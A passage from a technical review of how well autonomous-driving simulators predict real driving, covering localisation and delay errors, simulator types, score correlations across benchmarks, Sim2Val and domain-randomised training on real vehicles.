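**Localisation** is the car's estimate of its own position and motion. A simulator has exact values for both and often passes them straight to the planner. On the road, the estimate drifts and sometimes jumps. If the steering gain is high, a 20 cm jump makes the car swerve even though it has not moved sideways. A planner tuned without these jumps will end up with too high a gain.

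**Actuation.** This covers steering, braking, acceleration and the resulting motion of the car. Many simulators use a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, the car's heading ψ changes at the rate

dψ/dt = (v/L) · tan δ

where v is speed, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle. The formula has no limit on tyre grip. At 20 m/s, with L = 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 5 degrees, it gives a sideways acceleration of 12.5 m/s². Ordinary tyres manage about 10 m/s², so the simulated car follows a bend on which a real car would slide.

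A more detailed model also needs accurate measurements. In the small-car experiment, the simulated car turned left in a circle of radius 0.98 metres, while the real car's circle had a radius of 1.79 metres. The error for right turns was only 0.16 metres, and the team suspects that the simulator's makers had calibrated it on right turns. Steering tuned on that simulator would be too weak for real left turns. How a simulator executes a plan can matter just as much. Zhu and colleagues found that gains from reward training reversed under a different execution interface.

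### Delay and computing time

Many simulators also leave out the planner's computing time, an error that more realistic images don't correct. They stop the clock while the planner calculates, so a plan that takes half a second to compute arrives as promptly as one that takes a hundredth of a second. On the road, the car keeps moving during the calculation, and the situation has changed by the time it acts on the plan.

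Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, examine the problem where it is most severe. Theirs is a conceptual paper with no new experiments. They divide the sources of error into a physical layer (tyres, motors and the track surface), a cyber layer (sensing and position estimates) and an execution layer (computing and scheduling). Delay can enter at each layer and adds up. During a total delay of τ seconds, a car travelling at speed v covers

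d = v · τ

A race car at 80 m/s covers 4 metres in 50 milliseconds, about as far as a car in a city travels in 300 milliseconds at 13 m/s.

Delay also changes which setting is best. Suppose a controller corrects the car's sideways error y at a rate proportional to the error it measured τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −k · y(t − τ)

Without delay, a higher gain k always removes the error faster, so tuning for tracking error alone selects the highest gain available. With a delay of τ seconds, the car starts to overshoot the path when kτ exceeds about 0.37, and its swings keep growing when kτ exceeds about 1.57. At k = 5 per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives kτ = 0.5, so the car overshoots slightly and then settles. A delay of 0.4 seconds gives kτ = 2, and the car becomes unstable. The limits are tighter for a real car, because steering changes its heading before its position.

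A computer that usually responds in 0.1 seconds may take much longer when several programs share it. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that the longest delays often determine whether a race car remains stable, so an average can be misleading. They recommend publishing the full distribution of delays and testing controllers in simulation with added delay and slower update rates. If performance collapses suddenly as delay increases, the setting is unlikely to work on the car.

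A "performance flip" occurs when the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on real hardware. Such flips have been attributed to tuning that exploits unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensing. Ordinary cars stay much further from the limits of grip than the hardware in these tests, so sudden loss of control should be rarer. But delay still reduces their safety margins. A delay of 0.2 seconds uses up more than a fifth of the 0.9 seconds to collision that NAVSIM requires.

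### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues examined how researchers measure the gap between simulation and the road or try to reduce it. In May 2026, they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 4,195 publications in English from 2018 onwards. They removed those without verifiable peer review and those that were off topic or only reviewed other work, which left 235 studies. Three reviewers classified these studies. They agreed well on ten pilot studies, but later divided most of the screening among themselves and did not independently repeat it. The search also excluded unpublished work by companies, which do much of the tuning.

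Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap between simulation and the road, and the other 56 only measured it. Perception was the main focus of 84 studies, the scenario of 51 and actuation of 21. None focused mainly on localisation, although seven included it among their research targets. Only two of the techniques for reducing the gap modelled computing time. Research therefore concentrates on making simulations look and behave like real streets, and much less on the position errors and delays that can change the best steering gain.

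Nearly all the studies (94%) reported some measurement or validation. The reviewers sorted the main measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one family, and three used all four. Sensor comparisons appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34.

The review could not determine how many studies traced a simulator error to a change in the car's behaviour and then to a different test result. A study can report both image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. Sharper images may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error may turn a pass into a failure if the car was already braking late. Developers therefore have little reason to expect better planner settings from a new simulator just because it halves the error in its images.

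Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same software through matching real and simulated tests and reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Researchers could then change one component at a time to find the cause. The small-car experiment did this for perception by giving the planner true obstacle positions.

### Three kinds of simulator

| Simulator | What the planner receives | What it suits | Main weaknesses |
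|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level, such as nuPlan and TerraZero | A map and the positions of objects | Path and speed choices, over very many trials | No realistic sensor errors |
| Game-engine, such as CARLA | Artificial sensor data, or object positions | Whole routes, traffic rules and staged hazards | Artificial appearance and traffic |
| Reconstructed scenes, such as AlpaSim and World Engine | Images based on recordings of real streets | Planners that drive from cameras | Short scenes, and poor images away from the recorded path |

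Object-level simulators are fast because they do not render images. Their speed makes them suitable for tuning cost weights or following distances, and for self-play on the scale of GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion km. They can also find scenes worth testing in more detail. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that runs a camera-based planner's trajectories through a simple simulator of boxes and maps, then fully reconstructs only the scenes where the planner hit something or left the road.

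CARLA was the most common simulator in the mapping study, used in 45 of the 235 studies. No other simulator appeared in more than 16. Developers can stage the same hazard in CARLA repeatedly, which lets them tune a planner's response to red lights or jaywalkers. *REAP* (2026), which describes an automated parking system, says CARLA has robust vehicle dynamics but that its hand-built objects look noticeably different from real ones. A planner that drives from camera images may therefore need further training before it works on a real street.

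### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Neural rendering reduces the difference in appearance by building simulated scenes from real recordings. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. The software adjusts the blobs until images of them match the recorded ones, and can then draw the street from a new camera position. World Engine fits blobs to moving objects separately from the background, so a developer can move a parked car or make another driver cut in.

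AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, redraws the camera images from the car's current position at every step. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that the simulator checks for collisions and for the car leaving the road using map and ground data that are separate from these images. A blurred kerb in the images may therefore change where the planner steers without affecting the checks themselves.

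Images rendered from reconstructed scenes become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras never recorded the scene from there. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning in 3,968 such scenes. They ended a drive whenever the car collided or strayed too far from the human driver's path or heading, since the images usually became noisy afterwards. The planner therefore could not practise recovering from large errors, and it lost reward for a wide swerve even if that was the safest response. The team also lists pedestrians, whose shape changes as they walk, and low light as weaknesses. Participants in the study *In the Driver's Seat* also mentioned materials and reflections.

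Traffic in these scenes often replays the recording without reacting to the planner. The training method in *RAD* encouraged the planner to accelerate when a collision from behind threatened. On a real road the driver behind would usually brake, so a planner could learn to speed up unnecessarily. The best mixture of reinforcement and imitation learning had a collision ratio of 0.089, compared with 0.229 for imitation alone. But the 337 test scenes also replayed their traffic, so they would not have revealed this problem.

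World Engine can replace replayed traffic with rule-based cars or a learned model. Using the learned model to vary the training scenes raised the planner's closed-loop PDMS on rare scenes from 0.673 to 0.701. The model can also steer traffic towards near-collisions. This trains the planner on more hazards, but crash rates in the generated scenes then do not indicate how often the planner would crash in ordinary traffic. The test drives last four seconds, which is long enough for an emergency but too short to show whether the planner can handle a long wait at a junction.

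### Tuning a planner in AlpaSim

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they tuned a model in reconstructed scenes. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that people already use on real roads, and came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge. They trained it first on recordings of human driving, then on situations it reached while driving in simulation, where a program with access to the map showed it how to steer back to its route.

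In a test of 433 scenes, the simulated driving reduced off-road and off-route failures from 56 to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. The team trained only the steering and gave the planner no examples of slowing down, so the result is good evidence that AlpaSim can be used to tune steering but does not show whether it can be used to tune braking.

Replayed traffic makes speed difficult to tune. In one experiment, the team made the car stop exactly where the human driver had stopped and wait for the same time, but the score did not measurably improve. AlpaSim's scoring ignores traffic lights, so stopping at a red light does not raise the score, and if the car then sets off slightly late, a replayed car hits it from behind. Tuning a planner on this score can therefore favour running red lights.

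NVIDIA's training software for AlpaSim lets developers write their own rewards. NVIDIA's example adds points for progress and subtracts 10 times a collision measure, 5 times an off-road measure and 0.01 times the distance from the recorded path. The collision measure is named "collision_any", which suggests that it includes crashes caused by replayed traffic. If so, the planner could lose reward when a replayed car hits it from behind after a sensible stop.

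AlpaSim's controller caused another false alarm. It tracks each planned position and has no penalty for steering. When a plan required harder braking than the brakes could provide, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when the planner's output went straight to the controller. The spins stopped when Gao, Liu and colleagues added a layer that recalculated the car's speed within braking and jerk limits. Tuning a planner without that layer would have discouraged hard braking because of a fault in the simulated controller.

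Planners can also fail because the simulated images are unfamiliar. Four published planners that had never trained in AlpaSim failed at least half of the scenes, and the team warns that these results reflect unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as poor driving. Some of the improvement from training in AlpaSim may likewise come from getting used to its images. The tuned planner's score also rose from 0.182 to 0.460 on HUGSIM, a simulator it had not trained in. The planner is therefore unlikely to have learned only AlpaSim's peculiarities, but HUGSIM also reconstructs scenes from recordings and may share some of the same faults.

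### Generated worlds

Some newer simulators generate the camera images instead of reconstructing them. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that replaces AlpaSim's usual renderer. A generated scene does not have to stay close to a recorded path, but it can have other errors. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how thoroughly such simulators test a planner, lists unrealistic motion and inconsistencies with the map among them.

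Comparing two planner settings is also harder when the simulated traffic reacts differently to each. If one setting causes a collision, replaying the same traffic for the other would not be a fair test, because that traffic was responding to the first car. *WM-Cov* recommends generating the interaction again for each planner. A developer then has to run many versions of the scene with each setting to tell whether one setting is better or just encountered easier drivers.

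## Whether simulated scores predict driving

Developers use open-loop scores, which take little compute, to predict how a planner will do in closed-loop simulation, and they use closed-loop results to predict how it will drive on the road. Researchers have tested the first prediction on well over a hundred planners, but they have much less evidence about the second.

Most of the studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ compares only the rankings:

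ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's rank on one test and its rank on the other. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

### Distance from the human path

Researchers have doubted for years that open-loop errors predict how well a system drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the mean squared difference between a network's actions and an expert's correlated only very weakly with how well the network drove.

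In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a deliberately crude planner could score well on nuScenes without camera or lidar data. The planner was a small network whose only inputs were the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned path averaged 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, the best of the planners that used camera or lidar data.

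The command revealed part of the answer because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it to "left" whenever the human driver was about to move more than 2 metres left within three seconds. But without the command the error was still only 0.35 metres. The network did slightly worse on collisions, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. The collision test was also crude, since it divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed the main result, finding that camera-based planners matched a network of this kind only if they also received the car's own motion.

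On nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop scores gave nearly opposite rankings of the planners. The table shows results from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023).

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, non-reactive traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
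| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| UrbanDriver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |

For these six planners, the correlation ρ between the open-loop score and the non-reactive closed-loop score is −0.89. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, is a small network that takes as input the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, but nothing about other traffic. In closed loop its small errors accumulated, and in one example it drove off the road.

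Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that nuPlan's reactive cars may give the Intelligent Driver Model an unfair advantage, because the cars follow nearly the same formula. This advantage can't explain the whole result, since the model also beat the four learned planners when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

In one small tuning experiment, Dauner and colleagues lowered the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s². The model's open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 76 to 66 with non-reactive traffic and from 77 to 54 with reactive traffic. A developer who tuned this parameter on the open-loop score would have made the driving worse.

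A planner can still do well on both scores. PDM-Hybrid, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, scored 84 in open loop and 93 in closed loop with non-reactive traffic. It used PDM-Closed's trajectory for the first two seconds of each plan, and a network adjusted the rest. nuPlan's simulated controller uses only those first two seconds, so PDM-Hybrid's higher open-loop score than PDM-Closed came from a part of the plan that the car never followed.

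### PDMS and the CARLA driving score

PDMS was meant to be a better predictor because it scores collisions and progress instead of distance from a human driver's trajectory. Wang and colleagues tested this by collecting published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The progress and collision columns in the table are NAVSIM subscores, and a higher collision subscore means fewer at-fault collisions.

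| Planner | PDMS | Progress | Collisions | CARLA driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |

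The rank correlation between PDMS and driving score is 0.90. The two scores order only three of the 28 pairs of planners differently. SafeDrive ranks above VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on PDMS but below both in CARLA, and the top two planners, DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2, swap places. Distance from the human path again predicted little. A useful error measure would have a rank correlation with driving score close to −1, but for seven planners with published figures, the correlation calculated from the paper's table is −0.14, although the text gives −0.36.

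With eight planners, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. This is good evidence that PDMS predicts something about closed-loop driving, but much weaker evidence about which parts of PDMS are predictive. Progress had a correlation of 0.83 with driving score and collisions only 0.45, but the intervals, about 0.30 to 0.97 and −0.37 to 0.88, overlap heavily. The collision subscores also span less than two points, which leaves little variation to correlate with driving score. Wang and colleagues found that the product of the collision, drivable-area and progress subscores predicted the ranking as well as PDMS did, as did the sum of the last two, but eight planners are too few to choose between these formulas.

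Much of the 0.90 also comes from the large gap between weak and strong planners. The three planners with the lowest PDMS have the three lowest driving scores, in the same order. Among the other five, ρ is 0.60. PDMS is therefore probably a less reliable guide for a developer choosing between two good settings than the 0.90 suggests.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, because CARLA penalises slow driving. But SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 or Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in CARLA, and the comparison used the Bench2Drive protocol that scores slow driving separately, as efficiency. The three reversals involve gaps of 6 to 9 points. Chance may explain some of these reversals, since driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner and most published scores come from a single run.

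The eight planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. A planner with a better network may score higher on both benchmarks for that reason alone, so the correlation doesn't show that raising one planner's PDMS will raise its driving score.

### Versions of the same planner

Tuning usually compares versions of one planner, so correlations within a single design matter more than correlations across designs, and the two can differ. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of networks, but not across families.

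Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found weaker correlations among versions of one planner, TransFuser. They made 82 versions by changing its image network, its sensors and the length of its training. To get a wider range of ability, they also randomly switched off 10% to 30% of some networks during driving, a technique called dropout. Each version then drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km.

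Two open-loop measures that count steering errors above a threshold had predicted success on simpler CARLA routes, but their Pearson correlations with driving score were now 0.22 and 0.56. The best of the earlier measures reached a correlation of about 0.61.

Aich and colleagues got a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the network was unsure. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input with different parts switched off (dropout) and checking how much the predictions varied. Replacing dropout with several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80. The team also optimised how much each kind of error contributed, so part of the advantage may come from fitting the measure to these particular models.

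Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves more than half of the variation in driving score unexplained (1 − 0.69² = 0.52). NAVSIM's score, PDMS, had a weaker correlation than that in the same experiment, and a weaker one than it had on nuPlan. This doesn't contradict the 0.90 across eight designs, because the planners, scenes and type of correlation were all different, but it is a reason not to assume that PDMS will rank small variations of one planner as well as it ranked those designs.

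The best open-loop measure also changed on a real vehicle. Aich and colleagues drove a large remote-controlled car along a pedestrian walkway with five turns and three people crossing. On this route, the plain average error in steering and throttle predicted driving score better than the version weighted by uncertainty. In short indoor tests with traffic lights and moving toys, the weighted version was the better predictor.

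### Pseudo-simulation

Pseudo-simulation, the two-stage scoring behind NAVSIM's navhard test, also tests a planner from nearby positions prepared in advance. It needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive in nuPlan.

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation scores with closed-loop nuPlan scores for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. Pearson's r was 0.89 for the two-stage score and 0.83 for a single-stage score, so the two-stage score left about 21% of the variation unexplained, compared with about 31% for the single-stage score. With only a quarter of the prepared positions, the correlation stayed above 0.85. That makes pseudo-simulation a good quick way to discard poor planners before running longer tests.

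Several features of the experiment made a high correlation more likely. The 83 planners included some that hold a constant motion, and very bad planners are easy to tell from good ones. The two scores share most of their formula. The team also used the correlation with closed-loop scores to decide how to weight the nearby positions and combine the stages, so the correlation may be slightly lower for new planners.

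The planners in this comparison received the true positions of objects, so the comparison did not test the artificial camera images that navhard uses. Cao and colleagues tested those separately with Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. From the human driver's position, it scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with artificial ones. From the nearby positions, it scored 44.2. For this planner, changing the position therefore lowered the score far more than changing the images did.

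*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran camera-based planners in a simulator that can continue a scene for 16 seconds or more. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell as the drives got longer, and fell sharply once a drive lasted longer than the planner's planning horizon.

The rankings of individual planners can also reverse. On navhard, DrivoR has an EPDMS of 54.6 and Latent TransFuser has 23.1. When Zhao and colleagues ran both planners on the navhard scenes in closed loop for eight seconds, using BridgeSim, Latent TransFuser scored 50.1 and DrivoR 42.8. BridgeSim renders its own camera images, which neither planner had seen in training. Part of the reversal may therefore reflect how well each handles unfamiliar images, but the navhard score was still a poor basis for choosing between them.

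### Matched runs on real hardware

Comparisons between simulation and real vehicles cover far fewer planners. In *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on a one-tenth-scale car and in a simulated copy of its track. They paired three steering controllers with each of two path planners and ran each pair five times in each environment, for 60 runs in all.

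These six combinations ranked in largely the same order in simulation and on hardware. Spearman correlations between the two ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across measures of tracking accuracy and smoothness. With six combinations, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

The simulator was much worse at showing the path planner's effect. In simulation, switching planners changed the roughness of the turning commands by at most 0.030 rad/s². On the real car, the Hybrid A* planner made them rougher by 0.141 to 0.843 rad/s², depending on the controller. The simulated car followed its speed commands exactly, whereas the real one exceeded them by an amount that depended on the planner. A developer could therefore have used this simulator to choose a controller, but it would have made the choice of path planner look unimportant.

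Correlations also depend on how carefully the simulator has been tuned. Saeed and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on an indoor robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. After the researchers tuned the simulator's parameters, the correlation rose to 0.844. A simulator that fits nine models well may still predict a tenth poorly, so it is safest to check the simulator on planners that were not used to tune it.

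### Sim2Val

If simulated and real results are correlated, developers can use simulation to get more information from each real drive. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, does this with a statistical method called control variates. The method needs n scenes driven both on the road and in simulation, and k further scenes that exist only in simulation.

Suppose the aim is to estimate how close the car comes to other vehicles on average. If F is the real distance in a scene and G the simulated one, the estimate is

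μ̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ_extra − Ḡ_paired)

where a bar means an average. F̄ and Ḡ_paired cover the n paired scenes, Ḡ_extra covers the k additional ones, and β sets how much weight the simulator gets.

For example, suppose 100 real drives average 10.0 metres, their simulated copies average 11.0, and 900 additional simulated drives average 10.5. In simulation, the 100 paired scenes appear slightly roomier than usual, so with β = 0.8 the estimate drops to 10.0 + 0.8 × (10.5 − 11.0) = 9.6 metres. If the simulator overstated every distance by the same amount, both simulated averages would rise equally and the estimate wouldn't change.

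With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · (1 − (k/(k + n)) · ρ²) · Var(F)

where ρ is now the Pearson correlation between F and G. Real drives alone would give Var(F)/n, so the bracket shows how much the simulator helps.

With a squared correlation of 0.568 (ρ of about 0.75) and nine additional simulated runs for each real one, k/(k + n) is 0.9, so the variance falls by 0.9 × 0.568, or about 51%. This makes the confidence interval about 30% narrower, which would otherwise take about twice as many real drives. More simulation would add little, because even an unlimited number of runs would cut the variance by only 56.8%. With a correlation of 0.3, nine additional runs per real drive would cut the variance by just 8%.

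Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings. They had 138 real intersection events and 781 additional simulated ones. Simulated and real closest distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 events. On a four-legged robot, where simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, the variance fell by less than 1%.

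Sim2Val measures correlation across scenes, using the same driving software throughout. A simulator can achieve a high correlation just by capturing that a crowded junction leaves less room than an empty one. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it could fail to predict the effect of changing the braking parameters. Sim2Val therefore gives a more precise estimate of how one version drives, but a high correlation is not evidence that the simulator can be used to choose between versions. To test that, a developer would need paired runs of both versions and would have to compare the simulated difference with the real one.

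### Rare crashes

A high correlation can also hide the failures that matter most. In the intersection data, closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. Suppose the simulator is typically within half a metre of the truth over 10,000 drives, but shows 5 metres to spare in the only drive where the real car crashed. Missing that crash lowers the correlation of about 0.999 by only roughly 0.00001.

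Correlating crashes directly doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. If none of the paired real drives includes a crash, F is zero in every one, so its covariance with the simulated results is also zero. The best estimate of β is then zero, and the estimated average is zero crashes, however many happened in simulation.

Near misses are common enough to correlate between simulation and real driving, but they help only if the simulator reproduces how a near miss becomes a crash. A simulator may predict gaps in ordinary traffic well but get wet brakes or a late detection wrong. Luo and colleagues say their method covers only average performance, and suggest extending it to the worst few per cent of outcomes. They also assume that the paired scenes are a random sample of driving, but companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous ones.

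### Correlation after optimisation

Developers usually measure the correlation between simulated and real scores on planners that were not optimised against the simulator, then use the simulator to optimise a planner. Selecting settings with high simulated scores can by itself lower the correlation. Suppose simulated and real scores are normally distributed across all possible settings, with a correlation of 0.90. Among the 5% of settings with the highest simulated scores, the correlation is only about 0.61. These settings score so similarly that the simulator's errors, though no larger than before, are large compared with the differences between them.

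Optimisation can also produce driving that the original sample didn't contain. For example, a correlation measured on gentle controllers is not evidence that simulated scores predict driving when steering gains are high enough for delay to make the car unstable.

DiffusionDrive is a possible example. Its second version, which learned from rewards, has a higher PDMS than the first. But in eight-second drives in BridgeSim, Zhao and colleagues found that the second version had a lower driving score (29.8 against 43.3) and completed less of its route (46% against 61%). The result was similar with reactive traffic. Both versions faced unfamiliar images, so the reward may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who relied on the general correlation between PDMS and closed-loop driving would have expected the second version to drive better.

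The practical solution is to measure the correlation again after tuning, using the tuned planner and some close alternatives. This takes new paired drives, because the old ones show how the old version behaved on the road. Luo and colleagues list adapting their method to changing driving software as future work.

### Proof that a simulator is credible

Regulators have a similar problem when a manufacturer submits simulated tests as evidence of safety. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive without constant supervision. According to *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024), a manufacturer must show that its simulation tools correlate with physical tests within the intended area of use. Agreement on braking behind a stopped car would therefore not justify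 simulated tests of merging. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also included a credibility assessment of simulation tools.

In a study at Volvo Cars, Fei and colleagues ran the same driving software in simulation and on a test track in three situations: approaching a stationary target at 70 km/h, reacting to a car that cuts in, and reacting to a stopped vehicle that appears when the car in front changes lane. They repeated each situation up to five times on the track and compared the recorded signals moment by moment.

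Simulated speed closely matched speed on the track, with a correlation of 0.99 in every run and errors between 2% and 9%. Forward acceleration matched less closely, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.96 and errors from 15% to 37%. Before the comparison, the team adjusted the simulated car's initial speed and sensor range to match the track. This was a sensible way to isolate planning and control, but the results therefore provide little evidence of whether the simulator can predict when a real sensor will detect an obstacle.

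A high correlation between two signals over time is easy to achieve because correlation ignores differences in scale. If a real car brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² and a simulated one brakes from the same speed at 2 m/s², both speeds fall linearly until the real car stops, so their correlation over that period is exactly 1. But the simulated car takes 100 metres to stop, twice the real car's 50.

Fei and colleagues therefore also report the size of the errors, and a run can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In the worst run with the suddenly revealed vehicle, forward acceleration had a correlation of 0.81, which counts as high on the scale they use, but an error of 37%, which counts as poor. If a regulator asked only for the correlation, a manufacturer could present that run as proof that the simulator is credible, even though the error suggests it needs repair.

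## Results of moving learned planners from simulation to real vehicles

The most direct test of a simulator is to put a planner trained in it on a real vehicle, but few researchers do this. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined around 100 peer-reviewed papers that used CARLA for reinforcement learning. The overwhelming majority stayed in simulation, and several groups left vehicle tests to future work. The review gives no exact count, and because it covers only papers that used CARLA, it may miss teams that work mainly on vehicles.

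The vehicle studies below all use zero-shot transfer, which means the network's weights stay fixed after training in simulation. Engineers may still measure the vehicle and adjust the software around the network.

### Varying the simulator at random

A planner trained in one fixed simulator can learn to exploit that simulator's errors. Domain randomisation makes this harder by changing the simulator's parameters from one training drive to the next. One simulated car might be heavy with soft tyres, and the next light with stiff ones. Training then raises the average reward over all these cars:

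J(θ) = E[G(θ, ξ)]

where θ is the network's weights, ξ is the random set of simulator parameters and G is the total reward for a drive. The aim, as Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, is a range of simulated conditions that includes the real one.

In the earlier steering-gain example, the real car produced twice the simulated jerk, so tuning in simulation gave a gain of 2 when 1.41 was best. Suppose the developer is unsure of the simulator and trains on an equal mix of cars with the simulated jerk and cars with twice as much. The average cost is 4/k + 1.5k, which is lowest at a gain of 1.63. On the real car, that gain gives a cost of 5.72, which is 1% above the minimum, while a gain of 2 gives a cost 6% above it. If the original simulator had been right, a gain of 1.63 would have given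 a cost 2% above the minimum.

The range also has to cover the actual error. If the developer had varied the jerk evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 times the simulated value, the average would still be 1, and tuning would again choose a gain of 2.

An alternative is to measure the vehicle more carefully. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, recorded an electric wheelchair's movements and used 500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation to fit a simulator to them. On a figure-eight path not used for fitting, the average position error fell from 85 cm to 11 cm. A network trained in the simulator then steered the real wheelchair round a cardboard box in a corridor. Amano and Azumi warn that the fitted values are corrections to the simulator, not physical constants. The values may therefore work less well for movements unlike the recorded ones.

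### Adding real components in stages

Voogd and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Siemens, combined randomisation with the staged testing that carmakers already use. They trained a network to steer a small electric car, the SimRod, along a given path, while a conventional controller set the speed. The network was therefore a controller and not a full planner. Its reward at each step was

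r = (1 − |heading error|/max) × (1 − |distance error|/max) × (1 − |steering rate|)

where each "max" is the largest error allowed for that term. Because the terms multiply, the car can't make up for being far from the path by steering smoothly.

The team randomised the car's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness, and its starting distance from the path. Training began on artificial paths. When performance stopped improving, the team switched to noisier paths recorded from a real drive. Performance fell sharply at the switch and then recovered.

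Testing had three stages. In model-in-the-loop tests, everything was simulated. Hardware-in-the-loop tests added the car's real control computer and actuators, which can expose problems such as code that runs too slowly. Finally, the network steered the real car around a closed car park in Leuven, Belgium. Adding real components gradually makes faults easier to trace, since a new fault probably comes from the part just added.

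| Vehicle model used in training | Training paths | Average error in simulation | Average error on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Artificial, then recorded | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed | Artificial, then recorded | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Detailed | Artificial only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

The version with the lowest error in simulation was not the best on the car, where its error nearly tripled. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the simulated averages cover eight paths and the real ones four, and the version trained on the simple model has no result for one of those four. On the three paths that every version drove, the errors were 49, 34 and 53 cm, so the order doesn't change. However, most of the best version's advantage came from two paths, and on another it was slightly worse than the version trained on the simple model.

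Voogd and colleagues do not report how many times the car drove each path, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance. The steering wheel also locked at random in several trials, although the network usually recovered. Voogd and colleagues conclude that randomisation, recorded paths and a detailed vehicle model are all necessary. Their results support using recorded paths, but they report no test of the detailed model without randomisation, so the contribution of randomisation is unknown.

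The detailed model was also slower, taking 11.7 hours to simulate 100,000 training steps, compared with 42 minutes for the simple one. In the final version of the paper, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023) add that a second training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, did not produce a network that was safe to transfer. The result therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the simulator.

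### A map-like view for both worlds

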